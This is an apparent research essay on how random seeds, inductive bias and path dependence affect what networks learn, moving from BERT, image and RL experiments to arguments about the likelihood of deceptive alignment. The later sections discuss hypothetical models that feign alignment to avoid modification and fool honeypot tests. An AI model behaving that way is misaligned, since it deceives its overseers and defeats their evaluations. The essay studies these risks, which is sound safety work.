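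The thirty kinds of test fall into six groups, and the models were fairly consistent in all but one. The seed affected how heavily a model relied on the shortcut, but no seed produced a model that had clearly learned the intended rule. Even the best model had not fully mastered word order, scoring only modestly above the 50% that guessing would give on the swapped pairs.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points which a network with weak inductive biases is about equally likely to reach. Later work fits this idea. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that sorting models by how well they handled these sentences gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by loss basin. This links the geometry in the previous section to behaviour, at least for this task.

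D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five pretrained BERTs and found that the pretraining seed also mattered. They then compared the models on a dozen other stress tests and found that, with a few exceptions, models that did well on one test were not much more likely to do well on another. Choosing a seed because the model behaves well in one respect may therefore do little to improve its behaviour in others.

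### Same or different

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical, then tested them on other kinds of object. Their best model was a vision transformer already trained to match 400 million images to captions. After fine-tuning on pairs of random squiggles, it reached a median accuracy of 99.6% on such pairs.

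Four of the five seeds were also almost perfect on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs, but the fifth did much worse on all three. The results were similar for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters, where three seeds scored above 80% on every new kind of object and two scored substantially lower. No other combination of model and training set showed such a gap between seeds on all three tests.

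Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the split to the order of the training examples, because the models all started from the same pretrained weights. This assumes that the new classifier layer also started with the same weights in every run and that hardware nondeterminism played no part. Either way, the difference comes from chance in training, and it looks closer to all-or-nothing than to the smooth variation in the image stress tests.

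Five seeds are too few to tell how often the bad outcome occurs, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 70%. The two models also generalised best out of many combinations, so the result doesn't show that such splits are common. Later experiments on language models have looked at whether results for other abilities also fall into two clusters.

### Counter-evidence from natural shifts

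If the seed often chooses between rules that give different answers only under new conditions, results should vary more between seeds out of distribution than in distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, found little sign of this. They assembled ten tasks in which conditions change as they might in real use, for example when a model trained on data from some hospitals is tested on data from another, and trained at least three copies of a model for each task.

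| Task and change in conditions | In-distribution score (standard deviation) | Out-of-distribution score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Tumour detection, new hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 39.8 (0.2) | 29.9 (0.4) |
| Molecule properties, new structures | 34.4 (0.9) | 27.2 (0.3) |
| Wheat detection, new places and times | 63.3 (1.7) | 49.6 (1.9) |
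| Land use from satellite images, later years, worst region | 48.6 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries (correlation × 100) | 60 (6) | 45 (6) |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Product reviews, new users, 10th percentile | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) |

Koh and colleagues leave out the last two rows because the out-of-distribution score there covers a smaller group of people or comments, which by itself makes it noisier. For the other eight tasks, they report average standard deviations of 2.0 points in distribution and 2.6 out of distribution. The rounded figures in the table give averages that are even closer together, about 2.1 and 2.2.

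The scores fell on every task, usually by far more than they varied between seeds. On the wildlife photos, for example, the score dropped by 16 points, while the standard deviation between seeds stayed at about 1.3. Most of that drop was common to all the copies, so a better seed would have helped very little.

Koh and colleagues tentatively credit the design of their benchmark. Each task has training data from several sources, such as different hospitals, so a rule that works at only one hospital lowers accuracy in training. In the two-weight problem, one extra example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 1 would similarly leave (1, 0) as the only perfect solution, and the seed would no longer matter. Koh and colleagues also used a separate set of out-of-distribution data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, which may have filtered out some of the worse models.

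This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. Testing it would require training on the same tasks with data from a single source and checking whether the variation between seeds grows.

The type of test may also matter. McCoy and colleagues used sentences built to defeat one particular shortcut, and saw large differences in only one of six groups. Averaging scores over a broad test set could hide a difference like that. D'Amour and colleagues also found less extra variation on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings, than on the worst artificial damage. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation was about twice its ordinary value for ResNet-50 and five times for the larger model.

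The two omitted tasks also deserve more weight than they get in the averages. D'Amour and colleagues count performance on subgroups as a stress test, and for toxic comments the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 3.6 points. Small groups probably explain part of that increase, but finding out how much would require a check like the one on the skin classifier. I think the WILDS results are good evidence that seeds rarely change average scores much more under natural shifts than in ordinary tests, but weaker evidence about whether seeds change a model's behaviour in a narrow set of situations.

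### From different predictions to different goals

None of these experiments involves a model pursuing a goal. BERT labels pairs of sentences, and the vision models sort pictures into two classes. When BERT wrongly labels "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from the sentence it is paired with, it makes a mistake about language, which is closer to a failure of capability than to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

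The argument applies to goals only if an unintended goal is among the solutions that do equally well in training. CoinRun meets this condition, since running to the right earned full reward in training. But the CoinRun agents ran past the coin whatever their random seed, so the ambiguity in the training data did not lead to different behaviour between runs.

For this view to hold, the seed must also give each goal a realistic chance. Even if many solutions fit the data, training could find the same one every time. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they trained 100 copies of each of six network types on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others learned different rules in different runs. The architecture therefore helped determine whether the seed affected which rule a network learned.

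Finally, the learned rule has to guide capable action across many situations. The weights in the two-weight problem are a blend, and the BERT models' reliance on stereotypes also varied by degree. Finding that a model partly relies on a shortcut is a weaker result than finding an agent that reliably seeks a different object. Maze experiments test this more directly, because the agent has to choose which object to approach.

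Even if all these conditions hold, the argument implies only that results will vary between runs, not whether chance makes the average better or worse. In the same-different experiment, most runs of the best model learned the general rule, and one failed by chance. McCoy and colleagues cite the opposite pattern in work by Liška and colleagues (2018), who trained 5,000 small networks on a task that required combining known steps in new ways. Most failed, and a few generalised well by chance.

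## The view that data, architecture and loss settle the outcome

Several rules may fit the training data, but some correspond to far more settings of the weights than others. On this view, training nearly always ends in one of the rules with the most settings. The data, architecture and loss therefore almost entirely determine the outcome, and retraining with a different seed usually yields the same kind of model.

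### Why some rules take up more weight space

Suppose a tiny network has ten weights, each with ten possible values. One rule that fits the data needs particular values for three of the weights and works whatever the other seven are, so 10,000,000 settings produce it. Another rule that fits needs particular values for eight weights, so only 100 settings produce it. Someone who tries random settings until one fits the data will almost certainly get the first rule, because it is 100,000 times as likely as the second.

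Real weights vary continuously, so researchers speak of the volume of weight space that a rule occupies. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data occupy much more volume than those that don't.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for networks whose units output zero when their input is negative. If a small network with w units per layer and d layers can explain the data, a larger network with W units per layer and D layers has an enormous number of weight settings that do nearly the same thing. If someone draws the larger network's weights at random from all those that fit n training examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most roughly proportional to w·d·W·D/n. Doubling W about doubles this limit, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The proof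 covers only random draws, so it doesn't establish whether ordinary training reaches similar weight settings.

### Random draws compared with training

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training follows volume. For each function f that labels a training set S correctly, they compared two probabilities:

P_B(f | S) = V(f) / (total V of all functions that fit S)

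P_SGD(f | S) = share of training runs on S that end in f

V(f) is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce f. The B stands for Bayesian, because drawing random weights and discarding those that contradict the data amounts to updating a prior belief on evidence.

Their main task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They identified a function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions. To estimate P_SGD, they trained a million networks, stopped each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

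They estimated P_B by drawing a million functions from a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of random networks that is exact only when the layers are infinitely wide. They could not estimate it by drawing weights, because almost no random network labels 10,000 images correctly.

The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each total. On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images and the random draws 1.61%. A function's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under random drawing, which is close given that the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

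Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for photos of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of SGD. The agreement was weaker with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, possibly because that case required a further approximation. More training data made the agreement closer.

Their explanation is informal. Every function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If one function occupies billions of times more volume than another, its basin is probably larger, even if training distorts the proportions somewhat. When the volumes are closer in size, other influences should matter more.

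An experiment with corrupted data fits this prediction. The researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, so that no simple function could fit them all. The trained networks mislabelled 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.80% for the random draws. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the random draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs.

The evidence for this view is therefore strongest when one simple pattern explains the training data, and it comes from two-class tasks with at most 100 test images. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that infinite-width approximations do not directly apply to practical networks.

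### Three functions and an unlucky seed

Even if training produced functions in exact proportion to their volume, it would sometimes produce an unlikely one. Suppose only three functions fit the data, and A holds 90% of the volume, B 9% and C 1%. Training then produces C once in a hundred runs on average. There is a 90% chance that none of ten runs produces C, so a team that trained ten models could easily believe that C never happens. The team would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

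If C is the unintended rule, the volume view explains why the risk in a single run is small, but the risk is not zero.

The agreement Mingard and colleagues found is also too loose for estimating such a risk from volume. If training and volume agree only to within a factor of ten, C could turn up in anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of training runs. In the digit experiment, 2.3% of the training runs, or about 23,000 networks, ended in functions that never appeared in a million random draws. These networks need not have been strange, since one extra mistake on the 100 test images counts as a different function. But volume alone would be a poor guide to how often training produces them.

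### Training without batch noise

If data, architecture and loss settle the outcome, training should work about as well without random batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. They computed every step from all 50,000 training images, then changed the procedure until it performed as well as SGD.

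| Training procedure | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 95.70% |
| All images at every step, otherwise the same settings | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, with an adjusted learning rate | 87.36% |
| Also a limit on the length of each step | 93.85% |
| Also an explicit penalty and a higher learning rate | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on groups of 32 images | 95.68% |

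The penalty is the implicit regulariser that Smith and colleagues derived, added explicitly to the loss. Geiping and colleagues thus removed the noise but restored its average effect. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD hardly changed its accuracy, as expected if SGD already applies it implicitly. Simple random noise did not reproduce the benefit of batches. One kind raised the accuracy of the unmodified full-data procedure only to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%.

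These runs still used random flips and crops. To remove this randomness from training, the researchers made ten altered copies of every image beforehand and kept them fixed. Training on all the copies at every step reached 95.11% accuracy, while SGD on the same copies reached 95.20%.

High accuracy therefore doesn't require randomness during training. But the initial weights were random, so training runs without noise could still produce different networks. The experiment also doesn't show that noise doesn't affect the average outcome, because the researchers had to imitate its effect to match SGD.

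In Mingard and colleagues' digit experiments, the effect of batch size depended on the loss. With cross-entropy loss and Adam, a variant of SGD, the error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, though a learning rate four times as high reduced the latter to 2.14%. With a squared-error loss, larger batches gave better results. Reducing noise by using larger batches can therefore improve or worsen the average result, even for the same network and task.

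### Finding networks by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without gradients. Their guess-and-check method draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. They found that, with very few training examples, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD.

Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If random networks labelled images by coin flips, about one in 65,000 would get 16 two-class images right, but only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would get 1,000 right. The conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* show guess-and-check on just 16 digits from two classes. For 100 to 1,000 images, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free search methods.

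In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) reproduced the result with a different loss, but could not reproduce it with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. They conclude that the result depends more on how the network's weights translate into functions than on the loss. Bad solutions with low loss exist, but randomly drawn weights in an ordinary network rarely produce them.

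Other researchers dispute the comparison with SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) also drew random networks until they fitted the data, using at most 32 training examples. According to Pakman and colleagues, these networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD, and Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to how the networks were initialised and how the loss was scaled. But Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger datasets and a method from molecular physics, and mostly found support for the volume hypothesis.

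Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, on digits and clothing photos. They used a guided random walk through the possible weight settings to estimate how many fitted all the training images and also reached a given test accuracy. This let them compare SGD with a typical network that fitted the images, without finding one by guesswork. As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, SGD's advantage generally shrank.

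The architecture also matters. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that guess-and-check generalises better as the network gets deeper, but worse as the network gets wider, to the point where gradient descent generalises better.

The volume view thus has more support when there is plenty of data. But even a huge dataset may contain few examples that distinguish an intended goal from an unintended one. In that case, the results from small datasets may be more relevant, though none of these experiments tests this.

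### Lucky seeds on new test images

If training nearly always finds equally good solutions, the differences in accuracy that engineers see between seeds need explaining. Keller Jordan provides an explanation in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data each time. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average.

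Jordan then split the test images into two halves to see whether networks that did better than average on one half also did so on the other. They did after only four passes through the training data, but after 64 passes the effect had almost disappeared. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

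His explanation is that the networks' errors are nearly independent. Each run has a certain chance of getting a hard image wrong, but an error on one image is almost no help in predicting errors on the others. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% actually did.

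If ε₁ to ε_n are the shares of runs that get each of n test images wrong, independent errors give an accuracy variance of

(1/n²) · [ ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + ε_n(1 − ε_n) ]

An image that half the runs get wrong adds 0.25 to the sum in brackets, while one that 1% get wrong adds about 0.01. The variation therefore comes mainly from hard images. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149.

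The small excess reflects real differences in quality between the networks. Variances add, so the standard deviation of true accuracy is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points (0.033 with unrounded figures). On an unlimited supply of similar images, networks from lucky and unlucky seeds would score almost the same.

Jordan also shows that test accuracy must vary somewhat between runs if the networks as a group are well calibrated. Good calibration means, for example, that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. For a two-class task with n test images, the variance in accuracy is then roughly the average error rate divided by 2n. An error rate of 6% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points, even if no seed is truly better than another. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

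This result holds only when training is stable. Fine-tuning the larger BERT produced real differences between seeds, as the previous section described. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, doubling the learning rate from its best value increased the variance in true accuracy about fivefold.

### Equal accuracy and different behaviour

Jordan's result is strong evidence that seeds barely affect accuracy in ordinary, well-tuned image training, but it doesn't show that the networks compute the same function. After 128 passes, two runs with different seeds made about the same number of mistakes, but on different images, and they still gave different labels to 5.19% of the test images.

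Stable accuracy in distribution also does not guarantee stable accuracy on other data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five sets of images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the standard test images and 0.071 on a newer set meant to resemble them. It rose to 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. At that level of variation, the best and worst of 50 networks will differ on the sketches by more than a percentage point on average.

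A network's accuracy on one set was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. The strongest link was between two sets that both contain many sketches, where accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. For every other pair, the figure was below 1%.

These differences in average accuracy are still small and are far from evidence that some networks have different goals. They do suggest that engineers can infer little about behaviour under new conditions from the harmless variation they see on ordinary tests. Jordan's correction also makes the WILDS comparison harder to interpret, because test-set noise could hide part of a real increase in variation out of distribution.

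Jordan cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) that may explain the pattern. In a simple classifier without pretraining, results on inputs outside the range of the training data can depend more on the initial weights. The two-weight model in the previous section is similar.

The experiments of Mingard and colleagues cannot detect this kind of difference, because they count two networks as the same function if the networks agree on a test set of up to 100 images from the same source as the training data. In the three-function example, A's 90% of the volume might be made up of two rules, one with 60% and the other with 30%, that differ only on unusual inputs. The experiments would show a single dominant function, but the seed would still determine which of the two rules the network learned.

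Pakman and colleagues raise a related objection to the volume hypothesis itself. The training set alone cannot determine which solutions generalise well, because that depends on which new inputs they are given. They consider a preference for simple functions the more basic explanation, though such a preference helps only when the intended rule is also simple.

When the rule with the most weight settings isn't the intended one, training may settle reliably on the wrong rule. In the ten-weight example, suppose that the rule with 10,000,000 settings is "run to the right" and the one with 100 settings is "reach the coin". If the chance of learning each rule is proportional to its number of settings, about 99.999% of seeds produce an agent that ignores the coin. A developer who trained ten agents would almost certainly see all ten behave alike, but this wouldn't show that they had learned the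 intended goal.

The CoinRun agents fit this pattern, though their consistency across seeds doesn't prove that volume was the reason. In the ten-weight example, choosing another seed would rarely help. Adding training levels with the coin in other places would help, because "run to the right" would no longer fit the data and only the 100 settings for "reach the coin" would remain.

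## What each view implies for deceptive alignment

More varied training levels can rule out "run to the right", but perhaps not every unintended goal. A capable model might fetch the coin only because it expects good behaviour to prevent training from changing it, so that it can pursue something else later. Researchers call this hypothetical case deceptive alignment. Training examples can't distinguish such a model from an honest one, because both give the right answer every time.

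Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. His argument depends on inductive bias, which he considers poorly understood, so he makes it twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low.

He cites the hundred fine-tuned BERTs and the erratic results of reinforcement learning as evidence for high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence is the work of Mingard and colleagues and grokking, in which a network does badly at arithmetic for a long time and then learns the exact rule. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects reality to lie somewhere between the two.

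Both arguments assume training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. Three kinds of model would then get perfect scores:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its designers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other goal, and does what its designers want in order to get through training unchanged.

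### High path dependence and the order of events

Early in training, a model picks up rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving to the right. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. If its proxies became perfect before it understood its training, it would be internally aligned and deception would not improve its score. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because improving either the proxies or the knowledge of the world brings diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve them together instead of finishing one first.

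He expects the model to come to understand the intended goal better than its proxies capture it. The model's score would then rise if training connected that understanding to its actions, which could happen in two ways.

Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the designers want, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer is hard to get right, because "do what this person says" and "do what this computer's instructions say" usually agree, and each case where they differ requires another correction. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother, but not if people raised it.

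Alternatively, training could extend a proxy goal beyond the current episode into the indefinite future. A model whose goal is to collect coins indefinitely, and which understands its training, has a reason to behave perfectly now so that it can collect coins later. It immediately uses all its knowledge of the intended goal, so training doesn't have to correct a pointer to that goal. Hubinger argues that this path is shorter and raises the score faster. Training can then do little to change the model's goal, because a model with the goal of collecting stamps would behave identically in training.

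A commenter on the talk doubts that making a goal long-term is a small change. The model must already be able to plan far ahead, and some proxies, such as "start wrapping up near the end of the task", have no obvious long-term version. The commenter also questions whether a model would understand what its designers want before it starts pursuing it. A model probably develops a detailed picture of what they want because that picture already guides its actions.

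Another commenter doubts that the argument describes path dependence, because it seems to assume that each step lowers the loss on the whole training set and that training never moves between states with equal loss. Under those assumptions, the order of the examples makes no difference. In real training, random batches do make a difference, as the perturbation experiments on image classifiers showed. But the commenter has found a gap in the argument, since Hubinger describes one favoured path and doesn't say where chance would send some runs down another. If he is right about that path, most seeds would lead to deception even with high path dependence, and the seed might mainly determine which proxy becomes the locked-in goal.

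### Could the intended goal come first?

The order in which a model acquires concepts and goals could also favour alignment. Developers first train a language model on general text, which can teach it what instructions and ethical rules mean before it has any goals. Later training only has to direct it towards concepts it already has. If its goal is its own mistaken idea of what the designers want, it can't be deceptive, because it doesn't know the idea is mistaken. Its mistakes lower its score, and training corrects them.

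This objection also relies on the fact that gradient descent takes small steps. Suppose that 1,000 episodes of training remain and a model cares only about the current one. Extending its goal to cover two episodes gives it no reason to pretend to be aligned, because training will end long after the episodes it cares about. Since the small change doesn't increase reward, the gradient doesn't favour it. On this argument, the chance of deceptive alignment emerging by default in transformative AI is below 1%. If the gradient doesn't favour long-term goals, a training run might still produce one by accident, but deceptive models would then be rare.

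Hubinger partly agrees about pretraining: he guesses that it won't produce deception by itself, because predicting text is a simple goal. Fine-tuning a model to win human approval makes the goal more complicated and the right proxies harder to learn.

When asked for numbers, he estimated about a 90% chance that deceptive alignment will eventually appear if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about a 30% chance of deceptive language models if GPT-style language modelling is the first route to transformative AI. He asked readers not to take these estimates too seriously, and neither they nor the 1% figure are measurements.

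A later commenter on the talk sees recent evidence that models can recognise evaluations as support for Hubinger's expectation that they would come to understand their situation. But the commenter thinks the analysis needs updating, because current models start from human text and often reason in writing, where developers can sometimes see deceptive plans.

### Low path dependence, simplicity and speed

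With low path dependence, the order of events in training matters little, and the question is which finished model the inductive bias favours. Hubinger compares the candidates by speed and by simplicity, meaning how little code it takes to write down the model's algorithm. Carlsmith, who wrote the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, considers many discussions of simplicity "problematically vague" about both what the word means and how SGD selects for it.

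Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models need about the same knowledge and planning, so only their goals differ in length. An internally aligned model needs a full description of the intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model needs only the simplest long-term goal, which doesn't get longer as the intended goal becomes more complicated.

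If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a deceptive goal that takes 20 bits to describe is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as an aligned goal that takes 30. Hubinger thinks developers could perhaps overcome a gap of 10 bits, but that a gap of 10,000 might require a fundamentally different kind of training. Nobody knows how large the gap is. With a 10-bit gap, about one run in a thousand would produce an aligned model by luck, but the developer couldn't identify that model from its behaviour in training.

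A bias towards faster computation favours aligned models, because a deceptive model must also work out that behaving well in training serves its real goal. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because developers build larger models so that the extra computation lets the models find simpler algorithms that generalise better. In a translation experiment he cites, models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

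The commenter who questioned long-term goals also challenges the simplicity argument. To imitate an aligned model, a deceptive one must have a full description of the intended goal in its knowledge of the world. If that description takes 1,000 bits, both models need them. The aligned model's goal can then be a short reference to the description, perhaps no longer than "coins for ever". This would remove most of the deceptive model's advantage, unless an accurate reference is itself long, as Hubinger argues. The simplicity argument therefore depends heavily on the length of that reference, which no one has measured.

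### Counting possible schemers

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to deceive its designers, but very few goals match what the designers intended. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer (another name for a deceptively aligned model) unless there is a reason to expect one of those few goals.

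Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that fits the examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong. Yet networks do generalise to new sums, and not because bad solutions are hard to find. When researchers rewarded a network for failing on new data, it fitted the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the new data.

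Belrose and Pope fault the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when nothing is known to favour one. For example, a die can point in any direction as it falls, but it almost never lands on a corner. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

One reply is that the counting argument should count weight settings instead of functions. According to the volume argument, this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, where he treats counting and simplicity as the same argument. He argues that "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and that each way to fill the blank is a possible schemer. He accepts that deception requires extra computation, which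 makes it less likely, and that counting provides almost no evidence about models incapable of this kind of scheming.

If Byrnes's picture is right, chance could determine a model's hidden goal but have little effect on whether the model deceives. Every seed would then produce a deceptive model, but different seeds could produce different hidden goals.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position, using Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two points on the edge and joining them. It is 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the line's midpoint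 anywhere in the circle. The share of friendly goals similarly depends on how we measure the space of goals.

A critic replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure. The post's author answered that this just counts measures instead of goals. The author also noted that, of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. On this view, counting provides some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the further the counting method is from how developers train models.

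The addition example shows that counting functions can't establish that scheming is likely, but refuting that argument doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely. An estimate as low as 0.1% needs direct evidence about inductive bias. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. For example, they argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. None of these arguments settles how likely scheming is when training is highly path-dependent, because counting ignores the route that training takes.

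### What path dependence includes

High and low path dependence may not be two neat alternatives. Hebbar and Hubinger, in the Alignment Forum post that defined the term, divide it into eight properties:

- Variance between runs: do different seeds produce different models?
- Sensitivity to the recipe: do small changes in the set-up matter?
- Distinct clusters: do the models fall into separate groups?
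- Stability of clusters: does a run that enters one group early stay there?
- Predictability from the middle: does a half-trained model show how the final one will turn out?
- Early intervention: do changes made early in training last?
- Survival of circuits: do structures that form early remain at the end?
- A general formula: can researchers tell which model training will favour without following it step by step?

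Answering "yes" to the first seven questions mostly suggests high path dependence, while "yes" to the last suggests low. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties go together but do not prove it. Suppose that half of all training runs give an agent the wrong proxy. The variance between runs is high, but a check halfway through training can predict the outcome only if the runs have already diverged by then. A late reorganisation of the network could also erase whatever the check found.

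The post is mostly neutral on how path-dependent training is, and commenters offered evidence for both sides. Language models of many sizes develop induction heads, structures that help them continue repeated patterns, at about the same point in training, which suggests low path dependence. But pretraining can also make a network less able to adapt to new data, an effect called ossification, which suggests high path dependence.

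High path dependence would make early checks and corrections more useful, but a developer who copied a safe training recipe with small changes might get an unsafe model. With low path dependence, nearly all developers who used the same recipe would get similar results, whether safe or unsafe.

### Independent and shared risk

Suppose ten developers each train one model with the same recipe. In one case, each run independently has a 10% chance of producing a deceptive model. In the other, there is a 10% chance that the recipe always produces deceptive models and a 90% chance that it never does.

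| | Independent risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given developer's model is deceptive | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of deceptive models | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is deceptive | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one is deceptive | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are deceptive | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If the risk is shared, the models all fail together, as they did for the twenty teams that used one seed, but here a new seed would not help. There is then a one-in-ten chance of having no honest model to fall back on. If the risk is independent, at least one model is almost certainly honest, but at least one is probably deceptive. Which case is worse depends on whether a single deceptive model could do irreparable harm.

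The two views also differ on what a developer learns from a clean run. Assume for now that a perfect test reveals whether a model is deceptive. If the risk is independent across runs and the developer knows that it is 10%, the next run still has a 10% risk after a clean one. If the risk is shared, one clean run shows that the recipe is safe.

A developer who considers the two cases equally likely should estimate the risk in the next run at 5% after one clean run and 2.8% after ten. If the first run is deceptive, the estimate should instead be 55%. One clean run and one deceptive run would rule out shared risk in this example.

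In practice, the developer wouldn't know the independent rate either. Even if 26% of runs were deceptive, ten clean runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

The assumption of a perfect test is the least realistic, since a deceptive model would try to pass. Hubinger expects that honeypots, tests that seem to offer a model a safe chance to misbehave, will catch some early deceptive models but stop working as models get better at recognising the tests. He also expects that retraining a model that fails would mostly teach it to be more careful.

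Suppose instead that a test catches a deceptive model half the time. With shared risk, one pass lowers the chance that the recipe is unsafe from 10% to 5.3%. If the test's misses were independent, passes from ten models would lower it to about 0.01%. But with low path dependence, ten deceptive models might all fool the test in the same way, in which case the chance would still be 5.3% after ten passes.

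## Reinforcement learning agents whose goals differ by seed

Small game-playing agents take much less compute to train than large language models, so a researcher can train the same agent hundreds of times from different seeds. The researcher can then put each trained agent in a maze with two objects and record which object it reaches first. The goals are trivial, such as reaching something yellow, but comparing them can show whether chance alone gives equally skilful agents different goals.

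### The coin, the wall and the yellow gem

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin after training on levels that always had it in the same place. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper on those agents, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested how much the coin's position had to vary in training to change this. They trained further agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, then tested every agent with the coin always in a random place. The more often the coin was randomly placed in training, the less often an agent ran to the end without it, and even 2% made a large difference.

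More varied training helped other agents too. The web page *coinrun videos* shows an agent trained on levels with the coin somewhere in the last 20%. It learned to fetch the coin wherever it was. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and missed apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen mazes without monsters and mostly avoided this mistake.

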